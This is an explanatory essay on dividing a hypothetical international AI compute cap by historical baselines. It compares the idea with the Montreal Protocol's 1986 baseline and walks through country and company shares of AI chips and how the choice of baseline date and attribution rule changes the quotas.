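# Historical baselines and the grandfathering of leading AI powers in compute quotas

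## Compute quotas, baselines and who holds AI compute now

A compute quota limits how much AI computing power a state or company may hold or use. Quotas appear in proposals to slow or control AI development by international agreement. If governments agree on a global ceiling, they also need a rule for dividing it, and the simplest rule gives each participant a percentage of what it already has. The 1987 ozone treaty worked this way, with cuts measured from each state's 1986 level. No international agreement currently limits AI compute, although several groups have published drafts of one.

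A grandfathering rule for AI compute would start from a very uneven distribution. Since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Five American companies own about 71% of the world total. Quotas set as a percentage of present holdings would therefore leave most of the permitted compute with one country and a handful of firms. Their exact share would depend on the unit of measurement, the baseline date, and whether a chip counts for its owner, its user or the country where it is located.

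### Terms

"AI compute" can mean either a stock or a quantity of work, and an agreement would have to specify which. The stock is the computing capacity of all the specialised AI chips that a state or company has. The quantity of work is the number of operations that chips perform, for example in training one model. Two companies with 1,000 identical chips each have equal stocks, but if one runs its chips around the clock and the other leaves them idle half the time, the first performs twice as many operations. The holdings and shares below are all stocks.

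Chips differ greatly in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any collection of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) with the same total performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

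Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This ratio is based on specifications on paper and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a good deal when running a trained model. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put one-year growth in the world's capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit compute. A limit written in H100-equivalents would not reflect that difference.

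Suppose two states own all the AI chips in the world, 80 units in one and 20 in the other, and agree never to have more than 100 between them. The 100 is the *cap*, and the part of it that each state may use is its *quota*. If they calculate the quotas from what each held at the end of 2025, those holdings are the *baselines*, and the quotas are 80 and 20. Giving the larger quota to the state that already had more is *grandfathering*. The first state is an *incumbent*. The second is a *latecomer* if it had planned to grow, say to 60 units by 2027, because it keeps its 20 units but cannot build the 40 more it had planned. A cap of 50 would reduce the quotas to 40 and 10 but leave the shares at 80% and 20%.

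### Why compute is the thing to limit

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but all of these are hard to ration. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make chips a practical point of control. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre with a large power supply. A seller or a government can prevent someone from getting chips. Computing power is easy to quantify and report. Finally, the supply chain is extremely concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*).

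*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the largest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at some $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP. Few organisations can spend that much, so an inspector would have a fairly short list of places to visit.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the case. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed cap would constrain less each year. Some specialised models could be dangerous even with very little compute. Controls also give people a reason to evade them. These objections apply to a compute cap however it is divided. Concentrated ownership, by contrast, makes holdings easier to count but makes it harder to agree on how to divide a cap.

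### Shares by country

The newest country figures combine trade records with Epoch AI's estimate of the chips that China makes for itself. The trade records show where advanced AI chips go after packaging in Taiwan, which handles nearly all of them. The United States accounts for 72% of the total since 2022 and China for 10%, as given above, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is still rising. In the first half of 2026 the United States took 78% of new compute, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

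Earlier counts used known clusters of chips instead of customs figures. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%. That method includes only the clusters researchers can find, and the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of world capacity. The customs figures are a better basis for a calculation because they rest on much broader evidence. The two methods agree closely on the United States and less well on China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at under 5% for 2025.

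China's share of AI compute also depends on the unit of measurement. 何 reports that it is about 18% by number of chips but about 10% by computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on slower chip models and export controls restrict what they can get. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch's ownership data, puts the share at around 11% by the chips' electric power. A grandfathered cap would therefore give China nearly twice the quota if the treaty counted chips rather than H100-equivalents.

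### Shares by company

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI calculates this share from chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Google had about a quarter of the total, roughly five million H100-equivalents, and Meta had about 2.3 million.

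The companies that own the chips are often different from the companies that train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use at five leading developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
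|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had delivered roughly 20 million by then, so the five developers used a little under a third of them. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, served other cloud customers, or had not yet been installed.

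Enough chips have been delivered but are not yet running to matter for a baseline. If chips take three months to go from delivery to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If they take six months, the figure is about 12 million. An agreement that measured "holdings" would have to state whether chips that are not yet running count. Including them would most benefit companies in the middle of a large build-out.

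The intervals in the table are wide as well. OpenAI's runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, even though OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total power capacity year by year. These outside estimates, drawn from financial reports, analysts and press coverage, are good enough to show roughly how compute is distributed, but a treaty would need declarations and inspections to set anyone's baseline.

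### Why published US shares differ

Some counts put the American share of world compute at about three quarters, and others above 90%. Much of the gap comes from three ways of attributing the same chip. If an American cloud company owns a data centre in Japan and rents its chips to a Chinese developer, the chips are Japanese by host country, American by owner and Chinese by user. Such cases are common enough to affect the totals. American cloud companies often build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out.

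The problem also arises inside one country. xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. Epoch counts rented chips under their owner in its ownership figures and under the renter in its user figures, so both companies have a claim to the same machines.

The 72% and the three quarters are shares of the world total, counted by host country. Shares above 90% usually leave out the rest of the world. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at nine to one, or 90% of the two countries' combined total. On the customs figures, the American share of that combined total is 72 out of 82, or 88%.

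Smuggling accounts for some of what remains. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its ownership figures for China, but in a separate report it estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, of which some 1.3 million is in the ownership figures. The five large American owners had about 14.2 million (71% of 20 million). Their share of the two-country total is 91–92% if only the recorded Chinese chips are counted, 88% with the median estimate of smuggled chips added, and about 83% with the highest estimate. Any chips that Chinese companies rent from the five American owners count as American here, because Epoch assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

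Governments negotiating a baseline would have a stake in these choices. China could raise its quota by declaring its smuggled chips, but it would have to admit to having them. Countries that host foreign-owned data centres would do best under a host-country rule. That rule is also more practical, because a state can inspect buildings on its own territory more easily than it can trace its companies' property around the world.

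### How fast the total is growing

World compute grows so quickly that the date of a count matters about as much as the method. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the commonly quoted rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

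Additions and stock are different quantities, but their growth rates converge. The stock roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million of those were new that year. If additions grow 2.5 times, 2026 brings another 33 million and the stock ends the year near 53 million, 2.7 times its starting level. One more year at the same pace gives about 137 million, 2.6 times as much again. Epoch's own figure for the growth of capacity over the past year is 2.6 times. For calculations that look ahead, 2.5 times a year is a reasonable round rate, and a slightly cautious one:

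stock after *t* years = present stock × 2.5^*t*

At that rate 60% of the world's compute at any moment is less than a year old, and only 16% is more than two years old. (Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but with growth this fast the error is small.)

Whether the pace will last is uncertain. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these give annual growth of around 2.2 times, at the lower end of the two to three times that Epoch AI considers likely for 2026. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and a few more years of 70% increases would require AI to speed up economic growth.

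## How the ozone treaty measured cuts from 1986

The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, gave each state limits calculated from its own figures for 1986. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which went into refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents for cleaning computer chips, and halons, which went into fire extinguishers. These chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. States adopted the treaty in September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. The treaty set no world total in tonnes, so the global cap was the sum of the national limits.

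### What the treaty counted

No government could measure CFCs as they leaked out of millions of refrigerators, so the treaty relied on factory and customs figures. The original text, printed in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), defines a state's use as follows:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Production means the amount made, minus any the state destroys by approved methods. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 40 counted as consuming 70 tonnes, even if some of it was still in a warehouse.

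Some of these chemicals do more damage than others, so before adding up its tonnes, a state multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, the harm it does relative to CFC-11. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the talks, and its *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the official record of a negotiating session in April 1987, gives the values that scientists recommended to the delegates: 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, and 0.8 for CFC-113. So 100 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 80. H100-equivalents weight AI chips in the same way.

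### The schedule

Every industrialised state had one limit on its consumption and, if it had factories, a second on its production. Both were percentages of its 1986 level. The 1987 text stopped at 50%, and later revisions took the limit to zero, as UNEP's *Article 2A* now has it:

| From | Limit in the 1987 text (% of 1986) | Limit after later revisions (% of 1986) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100 | 100 |
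| July 1993 | 80 | 100 |
| January 1994 | 80 | 25 |
| January 1996 | 80 | 0 |
| July 1998 onward | 50 | 0 |

The 1987 preamble named elimination as the "ultimate objective", but the schedule stopped at a 50% limit, which was to apply in every twelve-month period after July 1998 with no end date. Parties could cancel that last step only by a two-thirds vote of states that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption. Tightening the limits required the support of two-thirds of the states voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of consumption. The heaviest users therefore had the largest quotas and the most weight in any decision to change them. Later revisions dropped the weighting by consumption, and the consolidated text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* instead requires separate majorities among developing countries and among the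 rest.

### Capacity, production or use

The treaty has two limits because the United States and the European Community (EC, the forerunner of the European Union) could not agree on what to measure. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and, with Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted other states to do the same. The EC preferred to limit its factories' production capacity. The European Community (1985) pointed out that a ban on CFCs in spray cans left every other use free to grow. But a capacity freeze also allows growth, because a factory running at two-thirds of capacity can raise output by half. The *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (Council of the European Communities, 1991) later described the EC's earlier controls, which included a capacity freeze, as "of limited effect".

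By the end of 1986, the European Community (EC) favored limiting actual production of CFCs instead of production capacity. *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), its discussion paper for the first negotiating session, argued that limiting production would prevent CFCs from reaching the air and would be easy to enforce because there were few producers. Quotas on use would need detailed trade data, which did not exist. In April 1987 the EC's representative added that if supply shrank, the market would direct the remaining CFCs to the users who needed them most.

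American negotiators objected to how a production limit would affect importers. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the control articles for the United States, explained the problem in an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. About 40% of European production went abroad. Suppose Europe makes 100 units, uses 60 and sells 40 to a country without factories. If the treaty halves only production, Europe makes 50 and can keep all of them. Its own use falls by a sixth, and the importer gets nothing. If the treaty also halves each country's consumption, Europe may use 30 and the importer 20.

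Reinstein recalls working out the compromise over dinner with a friend from the European Commission. The treaty would limit both quantities. Neither had instructions that allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. The April record is consistent with his account, since the formula that the working group sent to governments was based on proposals from Sweden and the EC.

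Companies also had a stake in the argument. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that European producers wanted to keep their dominant position and put off the cost of switching. The American team once came across an official EC instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Reinstein adds that DuPont and other producers were already working on substitutes, while Britain's ICI had none yet. Both accounts come from the American side, and a limit that hurt the EC's exporters also suited American firms. The importer's problem was still real, whatever the motives of those who raised it.

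The difference between making and using would be even larger for AI chips, because a production baseline would favour Taiwan, while a baseline for holdings would favour the United States.

### Why 1986

According to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello 2019), a history of the American position, 1986 was chosen to prevent cheating. The first negotiating session opened in December 1986. By the time states knew what the treaty would contain, the year was over and nobody could raise that year's CFC production. A later year would have invited *baseline inflation*, in which a participant raises its use before or during the baseline year to get a larger quota.

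The two main parties, the United States and the EC, settled on 1986 early. In November 1986 the American government adopted a plan for a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by illustrative cuts of 20, 50 and 90%. The EC's December paper offered 1986 as one option, and by April 1987 its representative supported it. The Soviet Union, however, wanted the text to refer only to years after the treaty came into force. As late as July, a footnote in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) kept 1990 open as a base year for consumption, which would have given every state three more years to increase its consumption.

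A baseline set in a past year has the drawback of giving no credit for earlier cuts. According to Militello, the EC became the world's largest CFC producer after the American aerosol ban. Aerosols were the one use of CFCs for which good substitutes existed. A state that still used CFCs in aerosols in 1986 could meet much of its first cut by replacing them. The United States had already done this, so it had a lower baseline and could not use that option again. The treaty's preamble mentioned such earlier national measures, but the formula did not include them.

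Although 1986 was already past when it was chosen as the baseline, the data for it were incomplete. New parties had three months to report their 1986 data, or their best estimates. UNEP filled the gaps by sending governments its own estimates, which it would treat as correct unless they objected by 30 August. From these, UNEP put world consumption of CFCs and halons in 1986 at about 1,140,000 tonnes. The EC's complaint about missing trade data was fair, but the gaps did not stop the treaty from working.

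### Exceptions for producers

Some states had factories half built in 1986, and a strict baseline would have left these out. Article 2, paragraph 6 let an industrialised state add the output of such a plant to its 1986 production if it met four conditions:

- the state had the plant under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day of adoption;
- national legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987;
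- the state finished it by the end of 1990;
- the extra output did not push the state's consumption above 0.5 kg per person.

If a state produced 100,000 tonnes in 1986 and had a qualifying plant that made 20,000, its baseline rose to 120,000. At the 50% step it could then make 60,000 tonnes instead of 50,000. The clause suited the Soviet Union, which had objected to the 1986 baseline and whose five-year plan ended on the clause's deadline, at the end of 1990. The early cut-off dates kept other states from starting new plants to exploit the clause. A similar clause for data centres under construction would have far larger effects, because most AI compute is less than a year old.

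States that made CFCs could also exceed their production limits to supply developing countries. The margin was 10% of the 1986 level at first and 15% once the 50% cut applied. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the Los Angeles Times (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*) that the cut would really be only 35%. That is right for production, since these states could still make 65% of their 1986 level. Their own consumption still had to halve, because exports do not count towards it. After the parties moved to a phase-out, they reduced the margin in steps from 2003 and ended it in 2010.

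The last exception allowed transfers of production. Reinstein explained that a chemical plant cannot run economically below about 70% of capacity, so producers shrink an industry by closing some plants and running the others nearly full. If the remaining plant is across a border, one state has to give up production rights to another. The treaty called such transfers "industrial rationalization". In 1987 they were open to any party that had made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986, provided that the two states' combined output stayed within their combined limits. Later revisions opened them to every party. Only the right to make CFCs could be transferred this way. EC members could pool their consumption limits, but a developing country that wanted a larger share of CFC use could not buy it from a rich one. Each government decided how to divide its limit among its manufacturers.

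### The rules for developing countries

A baseline of 1986 would have fixed most developing countries at almost nothing. Argentina's representative raised this in April 1987, arguing that industrialised countries used several times as much per person and had caused more than 80% of the pollution. The working group had a Canadian proposal in front of it, which would have exempted countries using less than 0.1 or 0.2 kg per person for five or ten years. The final Article 5 was more generous. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg per person, now usually known as an *Article 5 country*, could:

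- delay every step of the schedule by ten years;
- increase its consumption in the meantime, up to 0.3 kg per person;
- use as its baseline either its average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower.

A developing country lost its ten-year delay if its annual consumption of the controlled chemicals rose above 0.3 kg per person during that time. Reinstein saw the grace period as being about future factories, since these countries had few existing ones to convert.

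Under the ceiling of 0.3 kg per person, an Article 5 country could in principle rise above the world average, which was 0.23 kg (1,140,000 tonnes among about 5 billion people). But the country's permanent quota depended on what it actually used in 1995–97, so a country that was still poor by then would be left with a small baseline.

This baseline also lay in the future, a problem the choice of 1986 had avoided for everyone else. Countries could raise their baselines by building factories before 1997, and only the ceiling limited how far. The same problem recurred when the parties limited HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs, and gave different groups of developing countries different baseline years.

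### Two countries under both versions

Two hypothetical countries have constant populations. Country A is industrialised and used 1.0 kg per person in 1986. Country B is a developing country and used 0.02 kg. If each had followed the 1987 schedule from its 1986 level, A would have ended with 0.5 kg per person and B with 0.01 kg. The ratio would still be 50 to 1, and only a cut to zero would have closed the gap.

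Article 5 improves B's position. The table assumes the best case, in which B grows so fast that it reaches the 0.3 kg ceiling by 1995:

| Year | A, 1987 text | B, 1987 text | A, phase-out | B, phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | up to 0.3 | 1.0 | up to 0.3 |
| 1995 | 0.8 | up to 0.3 | 0.25 | up to 0.3 |
| 2000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2006 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2010 onward | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

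(Limits in kg per person. The phase-out columns follow the schedule published by UNEP, which for Article 5 countries means a freeze in July 1999, cuts of 50% in 2005 and 85% in 2007, and zero in 2010.)

Under the 1987 text, then, even the highest quota a latecomer can get is less than a third of A's. To reach it, B would have to increase its use fifteenfold in nine years, or about 35% a year. If its use grows by 10% a year instead, its average for 1995–97 is about 0.052 kg, and its permanent quota is 0.026 kg. A may then use 19 times as much per person as B, and the text sets no date for this to change.

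The phase-out brings both countries to zero. It also reverses their positions from 1996 to 2010, when B may still use CFCs and A may not. A still has the advantage in total use, because it can use 5 kg per person between mid-1989 and the end of 1995, while B, growing at 10% until 1997, uses about 0.8 kg before it has to stop in 2010. After 2010, the 1986 baseline no longer entitles any country to use CFCs.

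A cap on AI compute would look like the ozone treaty's 1987 text. Governments might freeze the world's compute or cut it by half, but phasing it out would mean giving up AI. As long as the cap stays above zero, quotas set as a percentage of past holdings keep the baseline year's ratios between countries until the parties agree on another rule. The ozone treaty is therefore weak evidence that latecomers will accept grandfathering, because grandfathering had an end date in the version that almost every country eventually joined.

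Once substitutes arrived, CFC users could also switch to them, so B could have refrigerators without a CFC quota. Better algorithms are a partial equivalent for AI, but A can use them too, so they do not close the gap between A and B.

### India, China and the London fund

India and China stayed out of the treaty at first. Benedick (1999) reports in *Contrasting Approaches* that some populous developing countries had asked for limits per person, which the industrialised states "firmly rejected." An Indian diplomat described the matter to him as "rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

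Accounts differ on how much developing countries took part. Reinstein remembers them as basically absent and says that South Korea, which the Americans particularly wanted, did not attend in Montreal. The conference's Final Act, in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), lists South Korea, China and some thirty other developing countries as participants, with India as an observer. The Final Act is better evidence of attendance than Reinstein's memory, which may come more from the earlier sessions, where the detailed bargaining took place. In April, Ghana's representative complained that few experts from developing countries were there, and Colombia's representative complained that the working papers had not been issued in Spanish.

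The treaty could not have succeeded without the two largest of these countries, China and India, which had about 1.9 billion people between them. At 0.3 kg per person, they could have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, half of what the world used in 1986. The 1987 text gave them little reason to give up that prospect. Industrialised states promised to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid, without naming a sum. The treaty also required parties to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year, with bans on products containing them, such as refrigerators, to follow. Reinstein says the bans were aimed at countries like South Korea, which might otherwise have stayed outside the treaty and sold cheaper goods made with CFCs.

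The scientific evidence against CFCs grew stronger before the parties met in London in June 1990. In 1987 negotiators had relied on computer models, and no measurement had yet shown that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone over the heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere had already declined, and that CFCs had caused the much larger loss over Antarctica. According to Benedick, this evidence made a complete phase-out possible. In April 1987 the EC had called a 20% cut the strictest that enough countries would accept. By 1990 it wanted CFCs phased out by 1997, or at least before 2000, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). In London the parties agreed on 2000, and later revisions moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996.

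The second was money. The London meeting approved a fund of US$240 million, according to *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Andersen and Sarma, 2002), the UN history of the treaty. The London amendment committed the parties to meet the agreed extra costs of developing countries and to transfer the best available substitutes and technology to them quickly. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), India worried about depending on rich countries for technology, while help with the cost of conversion attracted China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By November 2023, donors had paid about $5 billion into the fund.

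Developing countries accepted time, technology and payment instead of a larger permanent share of CFCs, which everyone else was also giving up. They kept their separate baseline, and Benedick describes how India used the grace period to expand its CFC factories, hoping to become the main supplier to the developing world as production in the North closed down. But its neighbours were already switching to the new technology and stopped buying, which left India with more capacity than it could use. Most developing countries moved ahead of their schedules, and Benedick concludes that the ten-year delay was mainly symbolic. A government that built up AI compute before a baseline year would have little reason to fear being left with unused capacity, because demand for chips would continue under the cap.

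## What a baseline year would do to shares of compute

A compute baseline depends on what the treaty counts, which state gets credit for each chip, and the date of the count. Governments can dispute each of these choices separately, and any one of them can change a country's quota substantially.

### What to count

A treaty could count the chips each participant holds on a given date, the chips it acquires during a period, or the operations its chips perform. Counting acquisitions favours the participants whose compute is growing fastest. The United States has received 72% of all AI compute since 2022 but 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, so a baseline of recent purchases would raise its share by six percentage points.

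A baseline that counts operations favours whoever uses chips most intensively. Operators could raise their count by running pointless jobs, at little cost beyond electricity. Inspectors would also need reliable usage records for every data centre, whereas they can count chips by visiting.

Chips held are the most practical measure, although chips delivered and chips running give different totals. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had about 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. It owned about 852,000, but some were waiting for power. Counting all the chips it owned would raise its baseline by 9%. From here on, AI compute means chips held, unless stated otherwise.

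### A data centre in the Gulf

Suppose an American cloud company builds a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with 100 units of compute. It rents 70 units to an American AI developer and 30 to Emirati companies. The baselines then depend on the attribution rule:

| Rule | Added to the US baseline | Added to the UAE baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 100 | 0 |
| Host country | 0 | 100 |
| User | 70 | 30 |

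Under the owner rule, the UAE gets no quota from the building, although it provides the site and can inspect it most easily. The quota goes with the company if it leaves. Under the host rule, the UAE keeps the quota and can give it to a domestic firm. Gulf governments would therefore want as many foreign data centres as possible running by the baseline date, and the US government would want its companies to build at home until after that date. The user rule assigns quota according to rental contracts, which can change within months. The Emirati companies could double their baseline by renting another 30 units during the count.

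All parties have to use the same counting rule. If the United States counts by owner and the UAE by host, both claim the same 100 units. This double count raises the global cap in a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, where the cap is the sum of the national limits. Under a fixed cap, it shrinks everyone else's quota. If the United States instead counts by host and the UAE by owner, neither country claims the building, and its chips have no quota.

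The choice between counting compute by owner and counting it by host country will matter more if companies build abroad as planned. The data for the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), which come from Epoch AI's records, list known AI clusters by host country. In mid-2025, countries other than the United States, China and the EU members hosted about a seventh as much capacity as the United States. If all planned clusters are built on schedule, the ratio will rise to almost four-fifths by 2030. Many may be late or never built, and the list does not show how many would have American owners.

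China's share also depends heavily on which chips are attributed to it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies had about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in chips bought legally or made by Chinese firms, which is 7% of a world total of 20 million. Smuggled chips add about 450,000 and bring the share to 9%. Chips rented abroad add roughly another million and bring it to 14%. The largest uncertainty in the rented figure is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links Oracle with the Chinese company ByteDance. If Oracle owns the chips there and ByteDance uses them, the three rules credit them variously to Malaysia, the United States and China.

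A user rule would thus give China about twice the quota it would get from its legally acquired chips alone. The estimate of rented chips is very uncertain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. China would also have to show which foreign chips its companies use, and American export controls give those companies a reason to keep that private.

### One example, several baselines

The effect of the date is easiest to see with three hypothetical participants. A holds 80 units, B holds 15 and C holds 5. A's holding doubles every year, B's triples and C's quadruples. After two years they hold 320, 135 and 80. Each participant's quota under a fixed cap is:

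quota = cap × own baseline ÷ sum of all baselines

The table gives the resulting shares for several possible baselines.

| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Holdings after one year | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| Holdings after two years | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Average of those three counts | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| Chips acquired in the second year | 52% | 29% | 19% |
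| Holdings after three years, if growth continues | 47% | 30% | 23% |

If the parties meet after two years and agree to return to their starting levels, A must give up 75% of its compute, B 89% and C 94%. C's holding has grown sixteenfold, so it keeps one-sixteenth. In general, a participant whose holding has grown by a factor of *g* each year for *t* years must cut its compute by a fraction 1 − 1/*g*^*t*.

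An old baseline can hurt latecomers even if the world total does not fall. Suppose the parties freeze the total at 535 units, the amount they hold after two years, but divide it by the starting shares. A's quota is then 428 units, a third more than it has. B may keep only 80 of its 135 units and C only 27 of its 80, so both would be dismantling data centres while A built new ones.

### The actual history

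In the example the smallest participant grows fastest. Between the United States and China, recent history has mostly gone the other way. These are the shares of known cluster capacity by host country, calculated from the Federal Reserve data:

| Date | United States | China | European Union | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 40% | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| December 2021 | 37% | 38% | 9% | 16% |
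| December 2022 | 49% | 30% | 11% | 11% |
| December 2023 | 66% | 14% | 6% | 13% |
| December 2024 | 62% | 23% | 3% | 11% |
| July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 4% | 10% |

China's quota would be slightly larger than the American one with a baseline of December 2021, but only about a quarter as large with a baseline of July 2025. Returning from July 2025 levels to those of December 2022 would cut compute by 95% in the United States, 91% in the rest of the world, 87% in China and 81% in the European Union. The United States would lose the largest fraction because it has built the most since December 2022.

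These shares are rough, because the known clusters are a small part of world capacity and the Chinese figures are lower bounds. A few large sites can also change the shares a lot, as in March 2024, when recorded Chinese capacity doubled. The fall in China's share from 2021 to 2023 is too large to dismiss, but the rise in 2024 may reflect which clusters researchers happened to find.

Epoch AI's ownership series starts later but has much broader coverage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and reports that this share had fallen over time.

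By the end of 2023, according to ChinaTalk, Chinese buyers had legally imported about 218,000 H100-equivalents of American chips. The world stock tripled during 2025 to 20 million, and that year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024, which implies a stock of about 1.7 million at the end of 2023. China's share was then roughly 13%, though the inputs are rounded and anything from 11% to 15% is plausible. Under a world cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would therefore get about 1.3 million with an end-2023 baseline, but little more than 500,000 with an end-2025 one. The five largest American owners would get 6.3 million with their early-2024 share (63%) and 7.1 million with their end-2025 share (71%).

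The ownership series has several gaps that would matter in a negotiation:

- Coverage before 2023 is weak, and Epoch AI has data on Google's own chips only from 2023.
- The Chinese figures leave out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and every Chinese chip maker except Huawei.
- Around a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners whom Epoch AI does not break down in full.
- The split among the large American buyers rests mostly on analysts' estimates.

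None of these gaps is likely to reverse the trend. Both series suggest that China would benefit from an early baseline, set before American export controls began to restrict its purchases in October 2022, and the United States from a late one. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that incumbents want an old baseline and latecomers a new one.

An earlier baseline year may reduce an individual company's share of compute. OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later, a 17-fold increase, while the world stock grew about 12-fold. Returning to levels at the end of 2023 would cut OpenAI's compute by 94% and the world's by 91%.

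### Past, present and future dates

A past baseline prevents countries from inflating their baselines, as the 1986 baseline did for CFCs, but it disadvantages whoever has built the most since. Older dates also have poorer records, and a 2022 baseline would count chips that their owners have since scrapped. A date one or two quarters before the talks begin avoids most of these problems, because sellers' accounts and customs records would still be available and the baseline would leave out little of the present stock.

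A present baseline is fixed on the day of signing, so its date remains in the future for as long as negotiations continue. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, world compute increases by 58% in six months. Participants who expect a treaty can buy compute faster during negotiations, before the baseline is set.

With a future date, each participant can work out what an extra chip is worth. Under a fixed cap, the gain in quota is approximately:

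extra quota = extra chips × (cap ÷ sum of all baselines) × (1 − own share)

Suppose the cap is fixed at half the current sum of all baselines. A, with 60% of the total, gains 0.2 units of quota for every unit it adds, while C, with 15%, gains more than 0.4. A gains less because each added unit reduces the quota given for every existing unit, and A holds most of those. The extra chips are also useful until the cap takes effect, so buying them may be worthwhile even at A's lower rate.

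If every participant increases its baseline compute by half, their shares do not change. Under a fixed global cap, they will all have bought chips they cannot keep. If the treaty instead limits each participant to a percentage of its own baseline, as the Montreal Protocol did, the global cap also rises by half.

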